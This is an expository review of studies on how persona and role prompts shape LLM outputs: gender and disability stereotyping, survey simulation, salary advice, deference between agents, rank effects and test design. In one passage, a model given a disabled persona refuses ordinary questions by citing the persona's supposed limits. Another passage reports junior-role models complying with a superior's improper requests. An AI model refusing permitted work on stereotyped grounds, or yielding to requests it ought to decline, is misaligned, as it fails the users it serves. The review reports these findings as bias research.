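In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) examined whether a character's personality affects gender stereotyping. Six models wrote 23,400 short texts as working people in India, such as a teacher drafting a lesson plan. The prompts varied the character's gender, occupation and personality.

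The researchers compiled a list of about 200 stereotypically male words, such as "decisive" and "dominates", and another of about 200 stereotypically female words, such as "caregiver" and "empathetic". Software scored each sentence by how similar its meaning was to the male list minus how similar it was to the female list. Each text received the score of its most extreme sentence.

Manipulative and psychopathic personalities moved the texts towards the male list, but so did agreeableness, honesty and conscientiousness, by similar amounts. Openness and emotionality moved them towards the female list. These results only partly support Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that dark traits amplify stereotypes and kinder ones weaken them. The shifts were larger in English, although the Hindi texts leaned more towards the male list to begin with.

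A high score doesn't necessarily indicate stereotyping. If a model describes a female carpenter as decisive, the text scores as male even though she defies the stereotype. The lists may also measure personality instead of gender, since a manipulative character is likely to dominate people whether male or female.

As a human check, three annotators read 100 pairs of texts about characters with the same job and gender, one with an assigned personality and one without. They judged the text with the personality to be more stereotyped in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi pairs, compared with about 50% expected from random choices. These results support the finding that adding a personality increased stereotyping. They don't confirm the differences between personalities, because the annotators never compared a manipulative character with an honest one.

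Some systems have one model write the role descriptions for others, so a detail in that model's own role can affect the whole team. In *Identity by Design?*, Rampazzo, Ghanbari Haez and colleagues (2025) told 13 models to act as a psychologist who writes profiles for a project manager, several experts and a final decision-maker. They varied only the psychologist's gender between matched conditions and collected 42,045 profiles. GPT-4o-mini judged the gender of the person in each profile. The table shows the results for the experts.

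| Psychologist's gender | Male experts (%) | Female experts (%) | Non-binary experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 33 | 58 | 2 |
| Female | 47 | 48 | 1 |
| Male | 18 | 76 | 1 |
| Non-binary | 11 | 51 | 25 |

In the remaining cases, the gender was unclear. The models produced far more female experts when the psychologist was male than when the psychologist was female, which may be a form of gender balancing. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern. Nobody checked GPT-4o-mini's labels against human judgments, and it may have relied on stereotypes itself, for instance by labeling a warm description as female.

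### The cheerful stereotype

A flattering portrayal can still be a stereotype. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied Persona-L, which lets designers talk to simulated people with Down syndrome and bases its answers on real-world material. Ten caregivers and professionals created characters, talked to one and marked anything they found stereotypical.

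The participants found much of the content accurate, including the visual schedules and checklists that the characters used. They found the voice less convincing, because the characters spoke in long, polished sentences and were relentlessly cheerful. One participant thought the cheerfulness failed to reflect the range of emotions that people with Down syndrome have. Some of it may come from the product being designed to emphasise abilities over deficits.

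The participants also read stereotypes into the menus. The highest available age was 40 because the data covered people aged 10 to 40, but several took it as a sign that people with Down syndrome die young. One participant thought that working as a waiter was unrealistic for most people with the condition, a judgment that another designer might also consider a stereotype.

Persona-L's stereotype detector scored 99% on sentences about Down syndrome, but the test used only 34 sentences, and GPT-4 wrote most of the examples in the dataset by expanding 30 originals. A more important limitation is that the detector checks one sentence at a time. It would miss a character who is always cheerful, because a cheerful sentence is not a stereotype on its own.

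### Some group differences are real

A difference between two personas is not enough to show stereotyping, because real groups do differ. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, report that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles. A model that gave its liberal and conservative personas identical attitudes would therefore be wrong.

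To claim that a chatbot stereotypes people, researchers need to compare its portrayals with either data about real people or a norm. The data show how large a difference between groups should be. A norm is a rule about how the model ought to portray people, whatever the data show. For example, a careers website might want its male and female characters to be equally decisive even if a survey found a difference between real men and women. Researchers have to state the norm openly because people can disagree about it.

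| Study | Standard for judging the portrayals |
|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, *Marked Personas* | Human data: self-descriptions by Black and white Americans |
| Cheng and colleagues, *CoMPosT* | Norm: an answer should deal with its topic |
| Reusens and colleagues | None |
| Löhr and colleagues | None beyond the model's own usual score |
| Kumar and colleagues | Norm: lists of gendered words, with a check by three annotators |
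| Rampazzo and colleagues | None beyond a comparison between writers of different genders |
| Wu and colleagues | Judgments of ten caregivers and professionals, but not of people with Down syndrome |

The studies without an outside standard can still reveal a fault if a plainly irrelevant detail changes the result. For example, a psychologist's gender should not affect how many of the experts are women, whatever the right number is.

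### Speaking as a group or about it

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 people to test how language models portray 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, some participants belonged to the group and answered open questions as themselves, while non-members answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions when told to speak from a member's perspective.

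This design can show whose view of the group a model reproduces. Wang and colleagues expected models to reproduce the view of outsiders, because people rarely identify themselves in what they write online. The phrase "a blind person" is at least as likely to come from someone writing about blind people as from a blind writer.

They compared the texts on six measures for each of the four models. When the models described life in America as a white person, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons. This was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for a person with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for a non-binary person. On political questions, the pattern also appeared for women and Generation Z but largely disappeared for white people. It did not appear when the models, in these personas, judged whether a message was toxic or rewrote one in a positive tone.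 Because the six measures score the same texts, 23 of 24 is much weaker evidence than 23 separate experiments would be.

A model playing a person with impaired vision began one answer about immigration with "While I may not be able to visually observe the nuances". It mentioned the impairment even though vision had little to do with the question.

The models' answers also varied less than real participants' answers for nearly every group, on nearly every measure. The participants and an LLM judge placed the answers on five-point scales, and 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five points. Models playing non-binary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns. Real participants described more varied situations, and one of them used both "he" and "they".

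### Wider gaps and narrower groups

Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would have the same faults as long as developers trained them to predict online text. Three studies from 2026 allow a partial check, using survey answers instead of free text.

Chen and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models the demographic profiles of real respondents to an American survey and a survey of 63 countries. They calculated how much of the variation in answers depends on the group:

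η² = variance between groups / total variance

The stereotyping index is the model's η² (the share of variation explained) minus that of real people. In an extreme case, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. For Sonnet on the American survey, the median excess was 8 percentage points.

The index can rise even when every group's average is correct. Suppose two groups of equal size rate banks at 5 and 6 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. The variance is 0.25 between groups and 4 within them, so η² is 6%. If a model gets both averages right but reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, η² rises to 50%. A higher index can therefore come from exaggerated gaps between groups, reduced variation within them, or both.

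Asking for a single answer can also inflate the gap between groups. If 55% of liberals and 45% of conservatives agree with a statement, a model that always picks the likelier answer will make every liberal agree and every conservative disagree. Chen and colleagues therefore also asked the models for the probability of each answer. Llama 70B's median excess on the international survey fell from 14 points to 5, but Sonnet's on the American survey rose slightly, to 10, so the way of asking explains only some of the stereotyping.

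The errors would matter to anyone using simulated customers. When Chen and colleagues asked which demographic group held an attitude most strongly, the models pointed to the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. The simulated people didn't predict individuals' answers well either. A table of the most common answer for each demographic profile was at least as accurate as every model on the American survey, and 11 to 22 percentage points more accurate on the international one.

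*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) separated the components that the index combines and tested three newer models on American political surveys. The table gives the results for one survey, with the values for real respondents set to 1.

| Measure | Qwen 3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
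| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

All three models exaggerated the differences between the parties and understated the differences within each party. Opinions on different issues were also more rigidly linked, as the last row shows. A real person's view on climate policy only weakly predicts their view on veterans' health care, but it was a much stronger predictor in the models' answers.

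GPT-6.1 Sol had the most extreme results, but it answered all the questions at once, which may have made its opinions more consistent with one another. The real answers also came from a study published in 2018, and Americans may have become more divided since. The age of the data can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen and Gemma also exaggerated the party gap, by 39% and 56%, on a survey from 2024.

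Adding detail to a role prompt can make a model understate differences between countries instead of exaggerating them. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the differences in models' answers with the real differences between countries. When the prompt gave only a person's country, four open models produced differences that were 184% to 501% of their real size. With long descriptions of personality, beliefs and lifestyle, the differences shrank to between 14% and 59%. The method drew these details from the same pool for every country, so an Indian and an Australian could easily receive the same beliefs.

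The detailed personas still matched each country's real answers best in most of the tests. A researcher who checked only that match would have chosen the method that erased most of the differences between countries. The new measure is also limited because it ignores the direction of those differences, so a model that swapped the Kenyans' and Germans' answers would score 100%.

### Names, noise and stable differences

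Wang and colleagues tried three remedies. To reduce misportrayal, they replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because people's writing appears with their names more often than with such labels. This usually brought Black characters' answers closer to those of real Black participants, but it helped less with white characters.

They raised GPT-4's temperature to increase variety, but at 1.4 the model began to write nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's. For researchers who only want a wide range of ideas, they suggested describing characters by something other than race, gender, age or disability. Random personal details, such as a cat called George, produced the widest range in three of the four models.

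Random variation can also make a simulated public look more realistic than it is. In Bang and colleagues' experiment, higher temperatures, life stories and instructions to avoid stereotypes reduced the excessive agreement between opinions, mainly because each character answered more randomly. Real people mostly give the same answer when a pollster returns ten days later. Qwen's characters gave answers that were only 33% to 59% as reliable as those of real respondents. Fine-tuning a model on personas may not help either, since it increased the sameness in both cases that *The Chameleon's Limit* examined.

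Bang and colleagues therefore gave each character lasting differences, including a level of interest in politics, a set of values and particular issues on which it disagreed with its party. Characters with little interest in politics disagreed with their party more often, as is true of real voters. The researchers also sharpened the models' answers to make them more consistent, and adjusted the answers to match real survey totals for each party. Qwen's characters then reached 95% of human reliability, and their opinions on unrelated issues were only slightly more correlated than real people's.

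The method draws the differences at random, so it can make a simulated electorate more realistic, but it does not show what any particular voter thinks. It also takes each party's average opinions from a survey of real people, and a researcher trying to replace the survey would not have those averages.

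## Do the gender and rank of a role change how the model performs and whom it defers to?

A role's gender has little effect on how many exam questions a model answers correctly, but when models talk to each other, both gender and rank can affect whose opinion prevails. Researchers have tested both performance and deference because a model that portrays women as less decisive than men might do worse work in a woman's role or give way sooner in an argument.

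### Mothers, fathers and exam questions

Early results suggested that almost any role helps. *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?* (Zheng, Pei and Jurgens, 2023) tested three small open models on 2,457 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Adding one of 162 roles raised the average score by at least 20% over the question alone. Among the 50 interpersonal roles, gender-neutral ones such as "partner" did best, followed by male roles such as "father", then female roles such as "mother".

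Only the gap between neutral and female roles was statistically significant (p = 0.0045). The main results also average over prompts that gave the role to the model and prompts that gave it to the audience.

A later version of the paper, published in 2024 as *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, used 2,410 questions and nine models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Assigning a role no longer gave a general benefit, as most roles made no significant difference to the score and some lowered it. Neutral, male and female roles ranked in the same order as before, but the differences were very small. Matching the role to the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, raised the score by only about 0.4 percentage points.

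Zheng and colleagues also found that choosing the best role for each question would greatly improve the results. But the best role can be identified only after checking the answers, and 162 roles give a model many chances to answer correctly. Even if each role had only an independent 2% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would do so 96% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁶²). Methods that chose a role in advance were barely better than picking one at random, and for Qwen they were worse.

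### Personas that decline to answer

Other demographic roles had much larger effects on older models. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested 19 personas on 24 sets of questions about mathematics, law, medicine, programming and other subjects, using three role prompts and running each three times. Telling the models to be "a human", as a comparison, gave about the same accuracy as giving them no role.

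In the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the persona's gender affected accuracy far less than disability did. Accuracy fell by more than 35% on average for the personas "a physically-disabled person" and "a religious person". It did not drop significantly for a man, a woman or a Caucasian person, and the woman persona scored highest of all. The able-bodied and physically disabled personas differed significantly on 23 of the 24 sets of questions.

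In the disabled persona's case, 58% of the errors were refusals that cited supposed limits of the persona. When the researchers asked the same model directly whether disabled people are worse at mathematics, its answer rejected the idea. One of the role prompts asked it to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which may have made such refusals more likely. But physical disability is no reason to fail a history question, so the stereotype came from the model. Instructions not to make stereotypical assumptions had little or no effect.

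The evidence for GPT-4 Turbo is weaker. Gupta and colleagues counted a persona as biased if its accuracy dropped significantly on at least one of 24 sets of questions, and 42% of GPT-4 Turbo's personas met this standard. But if chance alone produced a significant drop in 2.5% of comparisons, 46% of unaffected personas would also meet it (1 − 0.975²⁴). The real false-alarm rate may have been lower, depending on how strictly the researchers compared their confidence intervals.

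Results from newer models mostly show small effects, although they come from different tests:

- *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) reports very high agreement among personas on tasks without sensitive content. The persona that best matched a demographic group's answers did not always belong to that group.
- *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) compared logic questions about people with men's and women's names. Accuracy differed by an average of 0.6 percentage points, and the largest gaps, a little over two points, went in opposite directions in different models. The names belonged to people in the questions, so this is only indirect evidence about roles.
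- In Suresh's SAT experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every question correctly as every student.

Professional roles may do more harm, as the title of *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) states. None of these experiments repeats the 2023 test of disability and religion on a current leading model, so they don't show whether those large drops have disappeared.

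### An exam and a salary

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found that personas had almost no effect in an exam but large effects in salary advice. In the exam, four models answered 100 questions in each of 18 subjects after prompts such as "You are a female." The researchers made 720 comparisons between pairs of personas within the categories of sex, ethnicity and type of migrant. Only five differences were statistically significant, and two after a correction for the number of tests.

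Chance alone might produce about 36 significant results in 720 tests at the 5% level, so five is suspiciously few. The test counts only questions that one persona answers correctly and the other doesn't. Its exact form needs at least six such questions, all favouring the same persona, to reach significance. With 100 questions per subject and nearly identical answers, most comparisons had little chance of detecting a difference.

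Adding up the published scores across subjects gives better evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 1,203 of the 1,800 questions correctly as a woman and 1,202 as a man, while GPT-4o mini answered 1,263 as a woman and 1,256 as a man. Gender made practically no difference to the total, at least in these two models.

In the salary test, the user stated a persona, such as "I am a female", named a job in Denver and asked what salary to request. The models answered 30 times for each combination of persona, field and seniority. Of 400 comparisons between personas, 111 (28%) showed significant differences, and the models often advised women to request substantially less than men. The researchers also combined the personas with the highest average figures into a male Asian expatriate and those with the lowest into a female Hispanic refugee. The models recommended a significantly higher salary for the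 expatriate in 35 of 40 cases.

The persona described the model in the exam but the user in the salary test, so the two results don't establish that a role biases advice without affecting knowledge. A third test, in which a user asked whether an exam answer was correct, falls between them.

| Task | Persona describes the model | Persona describes the user |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question | Almost no difference in accuracy | Where gaps were significant, the model accepted women's answers more often, even wrong ones |
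| Salary advice | Not tested | Frequent differences, often to women's disadvantage |

The grading result shows that giving a persona to the user instead of the model can matter even when the exam questions stay the same. To test the missing combination, researchers would have to tell the model "You are a female careers adviser" and have users who reveal nothing about themselves ask it about salaries.

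The task also matters. A multiple-choice exam question has one correct answer, which a capable model will usually choose even if the persona makes it slightly less confident. A salary request has no single correct answer, so a small shift in the model's expectations can change the figure it gives. Suppose it recommends $130,000 to 60% of men and 40% of women, and $120,000 to everyone else. The average gap is $2,000, although each answer looks reasonable on its own. Training text also contains real differences in pay between men and women, whereas a person's sex has no bearing on the answer to a physics problem.

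More recent models still give men and women different salary advice. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent four models 80,000 requests about job candidates who differed only in their first names and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was smallest in Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. If the recommendations were normally distributed, a randomly chosen man would get a higher figure than a randomly chosen woman about 54% to 65% of the time.

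The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate could negotiate. They gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and company shares and help with relocation higher priority for men. These differences closely followed the views of 500 Americans about which terms suit a traditional caregiver or breadwinner (a correlation of −0.71, with caregiving and priority for men both scored as positive). Like the earlier salary test, this one varied the gender of the person receiving advice, so the results show that a tutor or careers adviser can treat its users unequally, but not that making the adviser female would change its advice.

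### Whose answer the models adopt

A model's assigned gender matters more when another model has to decide whether to agree with it. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, had models debate political, ethical and social claims and solve graduate-level science questions together. To isolate the persona's effect, they wrote the opening answers and arguments in advance and changed only the label attached to them, so the female and male personas began with the same text.

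The table shows how often a model without a persona gave up its position on a claim after one argument.

| Persona of the persuader | GPT-4o (%) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 38.3 | 75.4 |
| Man | 71.6 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Woman | 77.0 | 44.6 | 80.4 |
| White person | 66.4 | 34.6 | 72.5 |
| Black person | 77.5 | 47.5 | 82.1 |

Men persuaded the models slightly more often than speakers with no persona did, and women had a larger advantage. The models therefore seem to have given women extra trust rather than distrusted men, although Li and colleagues describe both men and White people as less trusted. White personas did persuade the models less often than speakers with no persona, by 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points, but most of their gap with Black personas arose because Black personas persuaded the models more often than speakers with no persona did.

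The pattern for gender was less consistent on the science questions. Gemini adopted a woman's answer 52.9% of the time and a man's 43.6%, but DeepSeek adopted a man's answer slightly more often, 55.2% to 52.6%. Models were also usually more likely to agree with a partner who had the same persona. In debates where every persona was assigned a race, for example, Gemini adopted its partner's answer in 33.7% of cases overall and 46.0% when both speakers belonged to the same group.

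When the models worked alone, their accuracy varied by only 2.2 to 5.0 percentage points between genders, so differences in competence probably don't explain who gave way. But deference can change a team's accuracy, an effect that would not show up in tests of each model alone. GPT-4o's teams were about 10 percentage points more accurate when a Black persona started with the correct answer and a White persona with the wrong one than when the labels were reversed.

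### When one person has power over the other

Li and colleagues gave their speakers equal standing, but many real conversations are between a supervisor and an employee or an official and an applicant. In *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, Tan and Lee (2025) tested whether demographic details matter more when one person has power over the other. GPT-4o wrote 100 scenarios about work, health care, housing and other areas. In half of them, the person the model played had a clear advantage over the other speaker. In one of these, the model played a cautious supervisor deciding whether an employee could present a project to senior management.

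Five small models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemma 2 9B, replied as people of different ages, races, religions and so on. The paper refers to nine demographic categories but lists eight. Pairing the identities within those eight gives 111 combinations, and adding the version without demographic details gives the reported total of 112.

Tan and Lee compared each reply with demographic details to the reply without them. They measured semantic distance, the difference in meaning between the two, with the cosine formula used for persona drift. To calculate the win rate, they had GPT-4o mini judge which reply was more helpful, honest and harmless. The reply with demographic details scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and they averaged the scores over both orders of presentation.

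The replies changed more with the identity of the speaker the model played than with the identity of the person it addressed. They were usually closest to the replies given without identity details when the speaker was middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, White and politically centrist. The evidence is thin for Tan and Lee's conclusion that the models' default persona is also male, because the male speaker was closest to the default in two of the five models and the female speaker was closest in two others.

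Male speakers addressing other men had the lowest win rates of any gender combination in all five models. Old speakers addressing middle-aged people also tended to do badly. Gemma's old speakers sometimes used words such as "honey" and "kid" with young people, and one told a person facing eviction that help was not about "handouts". When Gemma played a Buddhist, its replies changed a lot in meaning but their win rate rose, so a change in meaning did not always indicate lower quality.

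Tan and Lee measured the effect of power by calculating the standard deviation of win rates across combinations of identities. For example, four combinations with win rates of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 would have a standard deviation of 0.07. A larger standard deviation means that the quality of the reply depends more on who is talking.

| Model | Equal power | Unequal power | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
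| GPT-4o mini | 0.052 | 0.080 | +55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.082 | +24.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.059 | 0.072 | +22.7 |
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 0.054 | 0.063 | +18.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.083 | 0.091 | +9.5 |

Variation in quality rose in all five models, and variation in meaning rose in four. But each win rate is an average over only 50 scenarios. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, random differences could move the average by about 0.06 (0.4/√50), which is close to the figures in the table. The combinations used the same scenarios, which would cancel some of this noise but not necessarily all.

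The unequal-power scenarios also used different stories from the equal-power ones. A request for a loan or a job may give the model more opportunities to stereotype than a conversation between classmates. Keeping the story the same and changing only the speakers' ranks would test the effect of power more directly.

### How a principal talks to a teacher

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) studied rank in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, using 14 pairs of professional roles, including principal and teacher, head chef and sous chef, and bishop and priest. For each pair of roles, they took about ten pairs of short descriptions, such as one of a mathematics teacher who likes creative methods, from an existing collection. Human judges saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the pairs they checked. Six models then played both sides of conversations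 between the paired roles.

Psychologists have found that leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than the people they lead. To test persuasion, the researchers began each conversation with two turns from an existing set of persuasive dialogues and varied whether the senior or the junior speaker did the persuading. They used GPT-5 to judge whether the other speaker was convinced.

| Model | "I", "me", "my": junior / senior (% of words) | "We", "us", "our": junior / senior (% of words) | Persuasion by junior / senior (%) |
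|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.08 / 2.02 | 3.91 / 4.07 | 20.5 / 26.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 25.0 / 30.9 |
| Phi | 0.35 / 0.36 | 1.30 / 1.34 | 18.3 / 24.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.48 / 2.39 | 4.13 / 4.30 | 16.9 / 18.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.32 / 1.66 | 2.94 / 3.66 | 19.5 / 23.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.15 / 0.77 | 3.15 / 3.71 | 15.7 / 18.2 |

The two GPT models showed the human pattern of pronoun use most clearly, while Qwen and Phi did not show it. In every model, the senior speaker persuaded more often, with the rate rising from 25.0% to 30.9% for Qwen. Models in junior roles were also somewhat more compliant when a superior asked for something they should have refused.

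The persuasion gap could have arisen because the junior listener deferred to rank or because the senior speaker argued more forcefully. The experiment changed both speakers' positions at once, so it can't separate these explanations. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by attaching different labels to the same argument. GPT-5's verdicts on persuasion matched human judgments only about 80% of the time. If it made the same mistakes regardless of rank, those errors would have made the gap look smaller than it was.

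Vijjini and colleagues also tested whether speakers matched each other's style in their use of eight types of words, such as articles and prepositions. People often do this, especially when talking to someone of higher status. Suppose pronouns make up 1% of a principal's words with other principals and 4% of a teacher's words with other teachers. When the two talk to each other, the principal counts as matching the teacher if the principal's rate is closer to 4% than to 1%, and the teacher counts as matching the principal if the teacher's rate is closer to 1%.

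The four open models matched on about six to seven of the eight word types, whichever rank they played. Junior speakers matched slightly more, but the difference was not significant. The GPT models matched on about four, the number expected by chance.

The principal and the teacher both count as matching each other only if the principal uses pronouns more often than the teacher, which reverses their usual styles. If both moved to 2.5%, neither would count. Scores near seven for both speakers therefore suggest that the open models often swapped the two styles instead of converging, which is not an obvious copy of human behaviour.

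### Telling the models to ignore rank

Vijjini and colleagues then described each effect to the models and told them to show it strongly, weakly or not at all. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen could largely suppress the pronoun effect, but GPT-5 could not. When GPT-5 was told to show no effect, the share of "we" words was still 0.69 percentage points higher for its senior speakers than for its junior speakers, compared with 0.56 points without the instruction.

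The results for persuasion seem to show the opposite, with GPT-5 the easiest to control.

| Model | No instruction: junior / senior (%) | Told to show no effect: junior / senior (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 / 26.6 | 15.8 / 20.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0 / 30.9 | 19.4 / 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7 / 18.2 | 1.6 / 1.8 |

With the instruction, GPT-5's gap shrank from 2.5 to 0.2 percentage points, but only because speakers rarely persuaded anyone. The senior speaker still succeeded about 13% more often, compared with about 16% more often without the instruction. The instruction seems to have made listeners reject nearly all good arguments, whereas a manager who wants a fair discussion would want those arguments to succeed regardless of the speaker's rank.

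Even without special instructions, larger models were less affected by rank. The persuasion gap was 6.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 in the 70B version. It also shrank in the larger Qwen and Mistral models.

The influence of rank faded only slightly as the conversations continued. Between turns 5 and 15, the persuasion gap fell from 5.9 to 5.1 points in Qwen and from 2.9 to 2.8 in GPT-5. Over the same period, style matching increased in the smaller models, while in GPT-5 the gap in "I" words narrowed and the gap in "we" words widened slightly. These changes are much smaller than those in the studies of persona drift, but the longest conversations in those studies ran for many more than 15 turns.

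### Titles and real ability

A model's assigned rank can affect both how often it defers to others and how often it persuades them. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano deferred to its partner 76% of the time when the two had equal status, but only 37% of the time when a prompt gave it higher status. Equally capable models differed in deference only when the prompt assigned ranks, whereas weaker models tended to defer to stronger ones even without status labels. A higher rank may therefore make a model ignore useful information from a partner that is just as capable.

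However, stronger authority does not always produce more deference. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) varied the source of a social norm from a casual remark by a few people to an order from senior management. Across eight models, average conformity stayed between 80% and 88% and did not rise steadily with authority. The models seem to have responded more to the existence of a norm than to its source. Conformity was also already so high for casual remarks that a management order could not have raised it much.

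Companies increasingly arrange models in hierarchies, in which a senior model turns its subordinates' work into a decision or report. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) proposes to test whether the senior model carries out the duties of its role. The model receives material written in advance by supposed subordinates, can read further documents, and must produce a decision, ruling or report. It may fail to do the job even if its writing is fluent and follows the correct procedure. For example, it could say "we" like a real manager but approve a report without noticing that the evidence contradicts it.

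## How can a test separate the effect of a role from chance and wording?

A test can separate these effects by asking a model the same questions with and without the role, in several wordings and several times each. The tester can then measure how much the answers vary with the role, with the wording and by chance. Most of the experiments described so far have only some of this design. BiasLens repeated every question but had no neutral role. *Stable Personas* used three wordings and fifty runs, but compared its personas only with one another and with no persona.

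### The same questions in every condition

Suppose a tester wants to know whether professional roles make a model more biased. The tester picks 50 professions and writes 20 questions for each. One question for the school careers adviser describes a boy and a girl with equal marks and asks which suits an engineering placement. An answer counts as biased if it picks either child and unbiased if it finds no reason to prefer one. The model answers all 1,000 questions in three conditions.

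| Condition | Text before the question | Wordings |
|---|---|---|
| No role | None | 1 |
| Neutral role | "You are a person" | 4 |
| Matching role | "You are a school careers adviser" | 4 |

The neutral and matching roles use the same four templates, such as "You are …" and "Answer as … would", so the choice of template affects both. The no-role condition has only one version because it has no role prompt to reword. Sampling the model five times on each prompt produces 45,000 answers.

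Suppose 20% of the answers are biased with no role, 24% with the neutral role and 28% with the matching role. The full rise of 8 percentage points has two parts:

matching − none = (neutral − none) + (matching − neutral)

Having any role at all accounts for four of the eight points, and the profession accounts for the other four. Without a neutral role for comparison, a tester would attribute all eight to the profession.

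A test of a long role description should include a neutral text of similar length for comparison, because extra text can change a model's behaviour whatever its content. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a control that replaced a set of facts used to steer a model towards a persona with neutral questions and answers of the same length, on subjects such as Antarctica. In Llama 3.3 70B, the neutral texts still produced effects of 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.88 for the persona facts.

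In another experiment, irrelevant text had little effect. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) tested whether reminding a simulated investor of its instructions keeps it in character, and used a notice about research purposes as a placebo. The measured probability of the intended persona was 66.5% with no reminder, 62.7% with the placebo and 87.3% with the real reminder. The size of a placebo effect is therefore hard to predict, so a tester has to measure it for each task.

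A low rate of bias may also mean that the role had little effect on the model's answers. Ren and colleagues therefore measured the intended change as well as the unwanted ones, and required a prompt to preserve at least 90% of the intended effect. When they told Qwen3 32B which colours a simulated person preferred, its colour choices became steady, but one version of the instruction also cut the effect of risk appetite on risky decisions to 82% of its usual size. In the careers example, the tester could check whether the adviser mentions entry requirements more often than the neutral role does.

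### Splitting up the variation

The tester can write each score as a sum of effects:

Yᵢᵣᵥₖ = μ + Iᵢ + Rᵣ + Wᵥ + (RW)ᵣᵥ + eᵢᵣᵥₖ

Y is 1 for a biased answer and 0 for an unbiased one, and μ is the overall average. I is the effect of the item, since some questions get biased answers in every condition. R is the effect of the role, and W is the effect of a wording that shifts all roles equally. RW is the role-by-wording effect. For example, "Answer as … would" might make the adviser more biased but leave the neutral role unchanged. e is the difference between samples of the same prompt.

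A standard statistical program can estimate the variance of each effect. The table gives invented results for the conditions that have a role prompt.

| Source | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Item | 40 |
| Role | 10 |
| Wording | 5 |
| Role by wording | 15 |
| Sampling | 30 |

Repeat stability is the share of the variance that stays the same when the tester asks again. If the tester repeats the prompt exactly, only the sampling effect changes:

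stability, same prompt = (σ²_I + σ²_R + σ²_W + σ²_RW) / σ²_total = 70%

If the tester also rewords the role prompt, the two wording effects change as well:

stability, reworded = (σ²_I + σ²_R) / σ²_total = 50%

The role's own share, 10%, measures how much the answers depend on the role, which is a separate matter from stability. Added bias is a difference between averages over the same questions and wordings:

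added bias = average score in the matching role − average score in the neutral role

A role may also affect some questions more than others. A complete analysis therefore includes a term for the interaction between role and question. With five samples of each prompt, the analysis can separate this interaction from chance.

The statistical model in *Stable Personas* had no role-by-wording term, so the effects of wording on particular personas were counted as unexplained variation. In a rough calculation from the published questionnaire averages for the moderate and severe personas, these persona-specific effects account for nearly four times as much variation as the wording effects that the two personas share.

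Effects measured with one prompt wording can also poorly predict effects under another. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 persona attributes in six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In all six, after the prompt was reworded, new estimates of the attributes' effects predicted answers to new questions better than the old estimates did. The old estimates often remained useful when only the examples in the prompt changed.

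More questions can't make up for using too few wordings. With N questions, V wordings and K samples, the variance of the difference between one role and the neutral role is

2σ²_RW / V + 2σ²_e / (N × V × K)

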